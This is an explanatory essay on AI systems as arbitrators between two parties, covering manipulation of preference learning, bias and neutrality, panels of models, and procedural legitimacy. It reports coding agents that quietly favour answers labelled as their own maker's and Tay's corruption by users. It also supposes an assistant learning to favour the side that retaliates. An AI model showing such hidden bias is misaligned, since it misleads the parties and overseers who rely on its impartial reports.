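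"Multi-Principal Assistance Games" applies an impossibility theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to a machine that learns from several people's demonstrations. The theorem applies if people can have any preferences, can't make payments, and are affected by their demonstrations mainly through what the machine learns. Under these conditions, a rule without randomness can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person decides or there are just two possible outcomes. A randomised rule can do so only by choosing at random among rules similar to these. The theorem doesn't cover the median rule, which restricts the preferences people can have, or the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which uses payments.

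Fickinger and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from the routes two people took across a small grid. The second person did best by taking their preferred route when paired with one partner, but did better by taking a misleading route when that partner was replaced by one with different preferences.

A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that a computer can find such misleading routes quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the robot. The paper compares the problem to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got Tay to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

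One suggestion is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. Suppose three people vote on three options and chance breaks any tie. One voter values the options at 55, 40 and 5, and the others have voted for the second and third. An honest vote creates a three-way tie worth 33 on average, while a vote for the second option secures 40. Now suppose the voter must first live with the option they vote for, for as long as the machine's later choice will last. An honest vote is then worth 55 + 33 = 88, and the strategic vote is worth 40 + 40 = 80.

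In this voting example, making the demonstration count as much as the later choice cuts the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation from a third to a ninth. If the demonstration matters enough, honesty is best under any rule. It has to matter more when a person's top choices are close in value, because someone who is nearly indifferent between two options loses little by demonstrating the wrong one.

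The assistant could let each head run the shared cluster for a week and watch what they do. B couldn't demonstrate a need for 90% overnight capacity without giving up most of the daytime capacity. But the trial would show only which arrangement each head liked best, not whether A barely preferred one while B badly needed another. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues prove that a machine that watches several people and then commits to a choice can keep making the wrong one even if everyone behaves honestly.

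### Feedback from people with a stake

The same incentives arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model on people's comparisons between possible answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

In one example, the first action gives two people half a unit each, and the second gives the first person three quarters of a unit and the other person nothing. A model that maximises the total should choose the first action. But if the first person's feedback implies that this action is worthless to them, its apparent total falls to half a unit and the model chooses the second action.

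Preventing manipulation completely can also lead to worse outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k people can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, which is half for two principals. This is again because such a method must follow one person or choose between two fixed options.

The paper's approximate solution is to estimate how much each person values each feature of the model's behaviour and take the median for each feature, allowing for errors in the estimates. People then have little to gain by misreporting, and the result approaches the best possible one as the number of people and the amount of data grow. This guarantee requires that people's values add up across known features and that the model can vary each feature independently, so it would not apply if, for example, more detail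 always meant less speed. The method is also poorly suited to two principals, because the ordinary median of two numbers is their average, which brings back the problem with the overnight requests.

Comparing reports from many sources can also encourage honesty. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a system that makes a source more likely to appear in a summary if its reports seem reliable. As the number of reports grows, honesty becomes at least as good as any other strategy. But a source in this system wants to appear in the summary, whereas A and B want a particular decision and might accept a lower reliability score to get it.

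*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes how all strategyproof rules work when people's values add up across features in this way. Each person in effect receives their favourite result from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports. The median rule for the cluster works similarly. If the fixed figure is 50 and B asks for 90, A can obtain any result from 50 to 90. If A honestly asks for 40, the result is 50, the closest available.

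One family of such rules lets people vote on each question the model will face and counts only which answer they prefer. Exaggerating gains them nothing because the model ignores how strong a preference is, but someone who cares a great deal has no more influence than someone who barely cares. Another rule picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It is strategyproof, but in the budget dispute it would give everything to either A or B.

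Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the system has accurately estimated each person's reported preferences. They leave learning from noisy feedback to work like that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Voting on each question also works better for large groups than for two people, because every question on which A and B disagree would be a tie, and the tie-breaking rule would decide it.

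## Neutrality and the choice of the decision-maker

If a tie-breaking rule settles every disagreement between A and B, the heads will want to know who wrote it and whether it favours one of them. An arbitrator is neutral if its awards don't predictably favour one side relative to what the evidence supports. The fair figure can't be the standard for judging the assistant's neutrality, because it is the assistant's own opinion and already includes any bias the assistant has.

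Neutrality is different from consistency, which means treating like cases alike, and from accuracy, which means coming close to what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports giving B 40, 50 or 60 units of computing, equally often. Three possible assistants would then do as follows:

| How the assistant sets x | Average award | Same evidence, same award? | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
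| Adds 5 units to what the evidence supports | 55 | Yes | 5 |
| Always awards 50 | 50 | Yes | 6.7 |
| Adds or subtracts 8 units on a coin toss | 50 | No | 8 |

The first assistant is perfectly consistent and the most accurate of the three, but it always favours B. An organisation that tested only for consistency and accuracy would choose it.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured bias and inconsistency separately in AI systems that choose remedies for complaints about US financial firms. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, regions, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Complaints written in styles typical of older, more educated and better-off people received slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in how often complaints won money exceeded half a percentage point. Two versions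 of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Putting every complaint into one standard style removed about 90% of GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social class, but did not make its decisions on individual complaints more consistent.

A decision-maker can also be consistent but biased. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested Jev and seven similar models, which return a probability for each allowed answer. When judging which of two answers was better, these models were more consistent than 2026 language models but also more biased. All eight changed some verdicts when the answers were swapped. If the assistant had this bias and its prompt always listed A first, one head would have a permanent advantage.

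### How vetoes make arbitrators interchangeable

In human arbitration, the parties usually help choose the arbitrator. Suppose an employer and a union in a pay dispute are given a list of five arbitrators, and each side may strike two. Two of the five tend to award less than the evidence supports, which favours the employer, two tend to award more, which favours the union, and one favours neither. If both sides know the arbitrators well, each strikes the two who favour its opponent, leaving the neutral one.

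An arbitrator who wants work therefore has a reason to decide as others would. Ashenfelter (1987), in *Arbitrator Behavior*, argued that the usual selection process should make arbitrators' decisions statistically exchangeable, at least in the limit, so that knowing the arbitrator's name would not help predict the award. Ashenfelter judged that the evidence available at the time supported this, but Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found considerable variation in individual arbitrators' preferences.

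An arbitrator's wish to be chosen again can also make her awards worse. Klement and Neeman (2010), in *Private Selection and Arbitration Neutrality*, consider parties who can see how often an arbitrator has ruled for each side but not whether those rulings were right. An unbiased arbitrator who has ruled for employers several times may believe the employer in the next case is right too. But another ruling for an employer could lead unions to veto her, so she may knowingly make the wrong decision and rule for the union to look impartial.

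Parties who expect an arbitrator to rule with her reputation in mind will prefer experienced arbitrators, whose reputations depend less on any one case. An employer might even veto a newcomer with a pro-employer record, fearing that she will rule against it to repair her reputation. An AI developer could create the same problem by training an assistant to rule for each side equally often, whatever the merits.

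### When only one side knows the arbitrators

Vetoes work differently if one side doesn't know whom to strike. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studies about 5,000 disputes between customers and financial advisers in the United States from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator, FINRA, generates a random list of arbitrators for each dispute, and the customer and the brokerage firm each strike some names and rank the rest. Most customers go through this once, while firms do so repeatedly and reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike.

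Arbitrators differed greatly in how they treated similar cases. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected from a list than those who gave above-average awards. If both sides had been equally well informed, leaning toward the industry would not have helped an arbitrator get chosen.

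Other results also suggest that information was the cause. Customers whose lawyers specialised in these disputes got arbitrators who awarded about 8 points more than the arbitrators that self-represented customers got. When FINRA limited the number of strikes in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

Suppose the parties in the example with five arbitrators are a firm and a customer instead of an employer and a union. The firm strikes the two arbitrators who favour customers, and the customer strikes two of the other three at random. Each of those three is equally likely to remain, so the average award is 5 points too low.

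Arbitrators can also respond to the firms' strikes. They are paid only if the parties select them, so they have a reason to become friendlier to the side that knows their records. Egan and colleagues modeled this competition and estimated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award from 53% to 61% of the claim, or by about $60,000. Striking from a given pool accounts for 60% of this difference, and the shift in the whole pool accounts for the other 40%. A single well-informed customer could avoid the effect of striking but not the shift in the pool.

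The model predicts that arbitrators who cared only about fees would all be as friendly to the industry as possible. They would then be interchangeable but biased. Interchangeability is therefore evidence of neutrality only if both sides know enough to use their vetoes well.

The same gap in information can make higher fees backfire, even though they might seem likely to attract arbitrators who set their biases aside. The model predicts that with uninformed customers, doubling the fee would lower the average award by 6 points, because arbitrators would try harder to please the firms. If customers were informed, it predicts that higher fees would bring awards closer to the middle.

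These estimates depend on the version of the study and on the model. In an earlier version that used roughly 9,000 cases, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018) found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 40% more likely to be chosen and that random selection would raise awards by 5 points. Both versions treat arbitrators' own beliefs as the standard of a fair award. About 40% of the arbitrators had worked in the securities industry, so those beliefs may also favor firms, and random selection would not correct that.

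### The Lemon test

AI models can differ as much as human arbitrators do. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customer disputes to Kleros, a platform where randomly selected jurors decide them. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test, published in July 2026, in which AI models decided 99 of these disputes under the jurors' rules. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results.

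A newer version, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with its predecessor in 88 cases. Of the 11 decisions that changed, ten switched from the consumer to the company and one switched the other way, so the consumer won only five cases under the newer version. If the versions differed only by random variation, changes would be equally likely in either direction, and a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

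The newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version treated this as a strong case of fraud. The newer one accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but still ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

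This was a more consistent rule, but the customer is nearly always the one who has to prove a claim, so applying the rule more strictly predictably helps the company. Whether that is a bias toward the company or a correction depends on what Lemon's rules require. Win counts can't settle the question because the 99 cases have no independently established right answers.

Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, who wrote the article, all hold positions at Kleros, which sells dispute resolution by panels of jurors. They therefore have an interest in concluding that choosing a single AI model is risky and that a panel would be better. Their numbers are still informative, and they have released the data.

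Models also seem to differ in other kinds of dispute. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three older models judged 1,000 everyday conflicts that people had described online. GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person telling the story about 80% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so just over half the time. By contrast, a later OpenAI model was the least generous to Lemon's customers. A model's lean in one kind of dispute may be a poor predictor of its lean in another.

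A model can also apply a rule consistently but differently from other models. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models as judges of Korean customer-support conversations. Five of them were highly consistent when they judged the same conversation again. But when clients only hinted that an exception applied to them, the share of verdicts that followed the rule's literal wording ranged from 43% to 92% across models.

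### Disputed bets on Polymarket

On Polymarket, people bet on questions about real events. If they dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to decide 259 such disputes three times each. Each model's majority answer agreed with the vote in 71% to 90% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed in 88% and gave the same answer in all three runs 96% of the time.

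The more consistent model did not agree with the vote more often. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 86% of the questions, compared with 64% for ordinary GPT-4o. But it agreed with the vote in 71% of cases, compared with 78% for ordinary GPT-4o.

The vote is a questionable standard. One market, with more than $200 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the token holders decided that this was not a suit. If a model had agreed with them, that would have shown only that it used the same definition of a suit.

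The models could also search the web, with only an instruction to ignore anything published after the vote. More importantly, the study counts disagreements without reporting which answer they favoured, so it provides little evidence on neutrality.

### Who controls the assistant

A and B probably have no say in which assistant their organisation uses. An IT manager might choose the model, a colleague might write its instructions, and the developer decides when to replace it with a new version. Any of them could unintentionally bias the assistant towards A or B. For example, an instruction to give weight to past usage favours whichever department already uses more computing.

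If A's deputy wrote the instructions, A might also know which way the assistant leans. A could run dozens of invented disputes through the assistant to learn which arguments work and when to refuse a settlement. This would be cheaper than a brokerage firm's research on human arbitrators and probably more accurate. The organisation could reduce this advantage by letting both heads test the assistant on the same terms.

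The assistant earns no fees, but its developer may want to please whoever chooses the assistant. A developer selling to the organisation gains nothing by favouring A over B. But if the assistant decided disputes between the organisation and its employees, the developer's customer would be one of the parties. Developers could then compete as the arbitrators in Egan and colleagues' study do, by offering models that tend to favour employers.

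A model may also favour the company that made it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade answers labelled as the work of different models, although one model had written them all. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex favoured the answers labelled as GPT-4o's on one of two datasets. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced them. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

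This could affect the computing budget if A's team built its products on Claude and B's team used OpenAI's models. The organisation probably couldn't detect the problem by reading the assistant's reasons, but it could swap the two company names in the file and see whether x changed.

### Joint choice and disclosure

The heads could choose the model together, each striking candidates after testing them on past disputes. This would protect both of them if they had equal access to the tests and at least one candidate was neutral. It would not help if every candidate favoured B, and it would offer little protection if the developer could later replace the chosen model.

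Existing AI arbitration gives parties a more limited choice. The American Arbitration Association and its international division offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*, both parties must agree to use it, and a human reviews every draft award. But the association's own AI governance committee oversees the model's outputs (AAA, 2025). Parties who consent are therefore trusting that committee and the human reviewers to notice if the model favors one side.

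If the version were disclosed, A and B would know when their decision-maker had changed. The Lemon test shows why they might want to know this, but they couldn't tell from a version number which of them the change favours. FINRA already sends customers a report on each potential arbitrator that lists past cases. Customers could in principle use these lists to work out how the arbitrators lean, but Egan and colleagues think few would, so disclosure alone can leave the better-informed side with its advantage.

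It would be more useful to run the old and new versions on the same past disputes and show both heads the results before switching. Suppose the organisation does this for 20 budget disputes, and the difference between the versions has a standard deviation of 5 units across disputes. The average difference then has a standard error of about 1.1 units, so an average shift of 3 units toward B would stand out. The test would show that the new version gives B more than the old one did, but the old one may have favoured A. To find out, the organisation would need an independent view of what the evidence supports.

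### Panels of models

Ast, George and Dean recommend panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to average out their leanings. This works well if the models lean in different directions. If one model gives B 6 units too many and another gives B 6 too few, their average is right. But if every model gives B 5 units too many, the average is also 5 too many, however large the panel is.

Majority voting can amplify a bias that the models share. If each model, independently of the others, found for the consumer in 40% of evenly balanced disputes, a panel of nine would do so in only 27% of them, and a panel of 99 in only about 2%.

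The Lemon results show how much a panel's decisions depend on its members. If ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude had voted on the 99 disputes, consumers would have won between four and seven, depending on how many of ChatGPT's three consumer wins were also Claude's. On its own, Opus 4.7, the model known to be closer to the human jurors, found for consumers in 14.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel can improve accuracy. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

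n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main set of questions, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6.

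The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main set, and the best single model was right 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of counting votes made little improvement. When all nine models agreed on the main set, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent models. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent models, and raised its accuracy slightly from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three-model panel was right 93.3% of the time on the same questions, so greater independence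 did not guarantee better decisions.

A unanimous panel can therefore look more convincing than it should. In October 2025, UNC School of Law held a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors in a robbery case based on a real one. The judge in the real case had convicted the defendant, but all three models voted to acquit. The models may have been right, but if their errors were as correlated as in Hossain and colleagues' tests, their three votes provided little more evidence than one vote would have.

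These correlations measure shared mistakes on questions with accepted answers, and models could share many mistakes without favouring either side in a dispute. But the results make it unsafe to assume that the leanings of models from different companies will cancel out.

A and B could also each choose one model and have the organisation average the two awards. If the available models ranged from 10 units in A's favour to 10 units in B's, and each head picked the model most favourable to them, the biases would cancel out. If the models ranged from 2 units in A's favour to 8 in B's, the average would favour B by 3. The heads couldn't detect this bias by comparing the models only with one another. They would need people with no stake in the budget to decide a sample of the same disputes, and those people might be biased too.

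## Perceived legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is the parties' belief that the decision-maker has the right to decide and should be obeyed, even by the loser. Even if outside judges confirm that the assistant favours neither head, A might still resent its decisions.

Perceived legitimacy differs from liking the result, thinking the decision fair, and complying with it. Suppose A asks for x = 40, B asks for x = 60, and the assistant sets x at 60, which leaves A with 40 units of computing instead of 60. A will probably be dissatisfied. A may still think the assistant considered the evidence properly, and so judge the procedure fair. But A may also think that dividing budgets is a manager's job, however carefully an assistant does it, and so not regard the decision as legitimate. Whatever A thinks, A will comply if the cluster stops A's jobs once they have used 40 units.

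Perceived legitimacy is best tested on the loser, because a winner would accept almost any decision. The loser's obedience is little evidence of legitimacy unless they could have got away with disobeying. For A, the useful evidence is behaviour the organisation can't enforce, such as whether A lets B's team use spare capacity or gives the assistant honest figures next quarter.

People's satisfaction with a result depends mainly on whether they think it is fair. Their view of the institution that produced it depends more on the procedure, according to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996). *High procedural fairness* reports that a bad result does less damage to people's support for a decision, and for the organisation behind it, when they consider the procedure fair. The procedure should therefore matter most to the losing party.

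### Control over the process and over the decision

In 1975 the researchers John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control that a procedure can give the parties. Process control is control over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, and decision control is control over the result. Parties to arbitration have a good deal of process control but give up decision control. In mediation they keep both, because either party can refuse the mediator's terms.

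People may want process control partly because it could help them win, but Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the result. In their experiment, some people commented on a work goal before the experimenter set it, others commented only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Those who commented afterwards judged the procedure fairer than those who had no say. Those who commented beforehand judged it fairest, so the chance to influence the goal mattered too.

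*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews later work on why having a say matters to people even when it doesn't influence the decision. The usual explanation is that letting people speak treats them as members of the community with views of their own. Speaking has this effect only if they feel that someone has listened and that their participation wasn't a sham.

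Having the opportunity to speak may affect perceived fairness more than actually speaking does. In an experiment with 100 students, *Action or opportunity* found that the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the students thought the procedure was, while actually speaking did not. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2002 study in which speaking made people judge a procedure less fair when it had little chance of affecting the result. That finding fits poorly with Lind, Kanfer and Earley's result. Perhaps people who go to the trouble of arguing a case resent learning that nobody could have acted on it.

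*Beyond 'Voice'* (Bies) reports that giving people reasons for a decision also makes it seem fairer to them, and that this effect is separate from the effect of giving them a say. Losers ask for reasons more often than winners do, and people accept specific, thorough explanations more readily than vague ones.

### What each format offers the loser

Mediation should do best by Thibaut and Walker's distinction, because nobody has to accept terms they dislike. For the same reason, it can't make anyone comply with a decision that goes against them, so if it fails, the parties still need someone to decide.

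A conventional arbitrator can respond to a good argument by adjusting the award. If A shows that one of B's projects will start a week late, the assistant can set x at 57 instead of 60, and A can see that the argument changed the award even though B still gets more. But an arbitrator could also make small concessions like this for show.

Under final offers, a party has more decision control in one respect, because its own figure may become the award. But the loser gets terms that its opponent wrote, and an argument that only partly persuades the arbitrator isn't reflected in the award. Giving candid reasons can make this worse. If the offers are 40 and 60 and the fair figure is 53, the assistant has to choose 60, and to explain the choice honestly it would have to tell A that it thinks B is getting seven units too many. A might accept this as the result of making too low an offer, or might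 conclude that the procedure is absurd.

If having a say matters mostly because it shows respect, whether the parties get a hearing should matter more than the format. Both formats can include a hearing, and both allow the arbitrator to give reasons.

These predictions remain largely untested, because experiments on arbitration usually end with the award. Corgnet, Gächter and Hernán-González point out in *The contractual dispute resolution game* that research on dispute resolution had left aside the parties' commitment to the result. The best evidence on how losing parties behave comes from studies of a single format.

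The results of final-offer arbitration may also look unfair to outsiders. Each case has a clear winner, so anyone can count wins. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) analysed police cases in New Jersey, of which employers won only 34%. A union that made more cautious offers than the employer would win more often even before an impartial arbitrator, but a mayor who sees the count may not find that explanation convincing. Such counts may have contributed to the perception that led New Jersey to change its default format.

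### Police work after a lost arbitration

Mas used the New Jersey cases to find out what police officers do after losing. The study matched 383 final-offer pay disputes in 255 cities with monthly records of how many crimes each city's police solved by making an arrest.

Before the award, police solved crimes at similar rates in both groups of cities, about 119 a month per 100,000 residents where they went on to win and 122 where they went on to lose. In the year after the award, the monthly figure rose by about 5 where the police had won and fell by about 7 where they had lost. After adjusting for statewide trends, city size and lasting differences between cities, Mas estimated the difference between these two changes at 15.7 crimes a month, or 12%.

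The gap opened about four months after the award and lasted roughly a year. It appeared for assault, robbery and property crime but not for murder or rape, which suggests officers held back where they had the most discretion. People arrested for felonies in cities where the police had lost were also less likely to go to prison and received shorter sentences. Mas suggests officers may have cooperated less with prosecutors. Reported crime rose by 5.5% after police losses, although the difference between losing and winning cities was small enough to be due to chance.

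Officers reacted strongly to a fairly small difference in pay. In the cases the police lost, their unions had asked for raises averaging 7.9% and the employers had offered 6.4%. Mas also found that performance fell more when the award was further from the union's demand, even after accounting for the size of the raise. When the police won, the size of the employer's rejected offer made no difference to performance.

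These officers complied in the narrowest sense, since they accepted the awarded pay and kept working, but they withdrew effort that no arbitrator could order. An organisation that checked only whether the parties had carried out the award would have missed the lost effort.

It is less clear that the officers thought the awards illegitimate. Nobody asked them, and they may have been angry with the city while accepting the arbitrator's right to decide. The comparison also can't separate the harm of losing from the boost of winning, because every case had a winner and a loser.

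Conventional awards might damage goodwill more or less than final offers do. Suppose A has asked for x = 37.5 and B for 62.5. Under final offers, the winner gets everything it asked for and the loser ends up 25 units short. If a conventional arbitrator set x at 50 after the same requests, each head would be 12.5 units short, so the total shortfall is 25 units either way. The conventional format does less damage if a shortfall of 25 reduces goodwill more than twice as much as one of 12.5. Final offers do less damage if heads resent large and small shortfalls about equally, because only one head then has a grievance.

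Mas found that larger shortfalls led to larger declines, which is evidence against the idea that all shortfalls are equally annoying. The finding doesn't show whether the damage grows faster than the shortfall. Researchers could look into this using New Jersey's later conventional cases, by checking whether arrests also fell after awards well below the union's request. They would have to allow for inflated requests, because a union that asks for 12% as a tactic may not be disappointed with 8%.

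### Contracts after a ruling

Corgnet and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on what people do after an arbitrator rules. A buyer and a seller agreed on a price for a number of toy cars, which the seller then had to assemble on a screen. The seller learned the true cost of each car only after signing and could then ask for a different price. If the buyer refused a higher price, an arbitrator decided. The seller could then deliver more cars than promised, or deliver fewer and pay a penalty of 80 experimental units for each missing car.

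In an experiment with 160 students, a computer acted as the arbitrator and adjusted the price whenever it could verify the seller's cost. It could verify the cost every time in one condition and only 20% of the time in the other. Pairs signed contracts slightly more often with the accurate arbitrator (83% of the time) than with the inaccurate one (79%). The difference may have had nothing to do with legitimacy, since accurate rulings also protected sellers from a rise in costs.

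A second experiment involved 140 students, some of whom served as arbitrators. Half of the arbitrators received only a fixed fee per case. The others received the fee plus 20% of the buyer and seller's combined earnings.

| After a ruling | Fixed fee | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivered more than promised | 4.1% | 12.4% |
| Seller delivered less than promised | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Arbitrator had cut the original price | 17.1% | 6.6% |

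All the differences were statistically significant except the one in short deliveries. Corgnet and colleagues interpret the extra cars as a return for favourable treatment. Arbitrators with a share of the earnings set higher prices than those on fixed fees. When costs had fallen, they cut the price in 2 of 31 rulings, compared with 8 of 28 under fixed fees. The total value of the cars produced was 11% higher when arbitrators had a share.

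Some of the short deliveries were probably not protests, because sellers had 60 seconds to assemble about five cars and had averaged only about three in the practice minute. The arbitrators with a share also dealt with the same three pairs throughout, while those on fixed fees received cases at random, so familiarity could explain part of the difference between the conditions.

Arbitrators who cared about total output gave more to the party that could still help or hurt the other. An assistant could likewise learn to rule for A if an organisation rewarded it for the combined output of A's and B's teams, and only A's team was likely to work less after a defeat. Total output might rise, but B would lose out because of how A's team reacts to losing.

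### Do people think AI judges are fair?

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on how Americans judge human and AI decision-makers. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about a man named John. In the arbitration version, John buys a $2,500 camera, finds what he thinks is a smudge on the lens and asks for a refund, which the retailer refuses. In other versions he asks for bail or for a light sentence. John loses in every version, so that a good result can't influence the ratings.

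The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Story | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
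| Camera refund (arbitration) | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Across all three stories, the algorithm's average rating was 0.47 points lower. This penalty did not differ significantly between the stories, so people were not clearly more tolerant of an AI that decides a refund than of one that decides a prison sentence. The story made a bigger difference. Participants rated an algorithm deciding bail as fairer than a human arbitrator deciding the camera dispute. They may have believed that John was right about the lens, or disliked that the retailer's terms had forced him into arbitration.

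A second experiment in March 2021 used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants. The algorithm's rating was 0.58 points lower than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by 0.30, and neither effect clearly differed between the human and the algorithm. An algorithm that offered both therefore scored about as well as a human who offered neither, but lower than a human who offered both.

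Participants doubted the algorithm's competence more than its ability to listen. Chen and colleagues estimate that 29% of the penalty came from a belief that the algorithm was less accurate and 27% from a belief that it was less thorough. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12%, and the belief that John had less chance to present his case for only 2%. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else about the participants influenced both their fairness ratings and their beliefs about the judge. If the shares are roughly right, good evidence of an AI's accuracy should improve its reputation more than a sympathetic manner would.

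Although the public has become much more familiar with AI since 2021, later experiments still find that people consider an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. They also suggest that this gap is easy to close. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Overall, participants considered a human who had seen a recommendation as fair as a human alone. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

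The amount of human review hardly mattered. In an earlier version with more than 4,800 observations, the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), the human judge conducted either a thorough review or a brief one, and even the brief review closed the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes people accept a flawed algorithm.

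All these participants were bystanders with no stake in the outcome, and the experiments measured their opinions of the procedure, not their willingness to obey. John's disputes were also with a retailer or the state, not with an equal. A department head who has just lost 20 units might care less than a bystander about who decided, or much more.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a working system of the combined kind. The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey.

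In the process Georgetown Law describes, one party files a case on the association's platform and the other responds. The AI extracts the claims, organises the submissions and produces an account of the case. It also proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for the parties to review. It then writes a case summary and a draft award based on the evidence and the law. The parties can give feedback on the summary to correct any misunderstandings. A human arbitrator trained by the association reads the draft and can revise it or reject the AI's analysis altogether before issuing the award.

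Letting parties comment on the summary is a promising way to give them a say. In the camera story, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and he had no way of knowing how it interpreted them. A party who reads the summary can see whether the system has interpreted an argument correctly. If A's main point is that a deadline has moved to May and the summary gives the old date, A can object before the decision is made.

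The association estimates that the system takes 20–25% less time and costs 35–45% less than traditional documents-only arbitration. Those estimates don't show whether the parties see the system as legitimate. More useful figures would be how often the human arbitrator changes a draft, how often the change alters who wins, and how many losing parties pay without challenging the decision.

Even if the rate of voluntary payment were high, A and B's acceptance of a shared assistant could be much lower. The system handles only disputes in which both parties have agreed to use it, so people who distrust AI can stay away, but A and B never had that choice.

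The human reviewer may add less than the parties think. Georgetown Law warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong, and worries that arbitrators could end up validating drafts instead of reasoning for themselves. The association could measure this by inserting deliberate errors into test drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. The parties' confidence in the human would be well founded if reviewers caught nine in ten errors, but not if they caught only two in ten.

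In the United States, that signature probably also has legal force. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes that under the current Federal Arbitration Act, courts can't enforce an award made without human involvement. Evans wants Congress to change the law, with conditions that include informed consent, explainable decisions and meaningful court review.

### Being heard without having any influence

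If a hearing makes people feel better about a decision because they could speak, an organisation could hold one, ignore what they say and still gain their acceptance. Lind, Kanfer and Earley showed that something close to this works on people who know the decision has already been made. AI makes it easy, because a chatbot can answer every complaint with an assurance that it has been understood.

The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges compute and don't deliberate, so they can't reproduce the feeling of being listened to, and any impression of justice they create won't last. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues quote, thought that adjudication consists in letting the affected party present proofs and reasoned arguments. In his view, anything that makes this participation meaningless would destroy the procedure's integrity, even if the parties were content.

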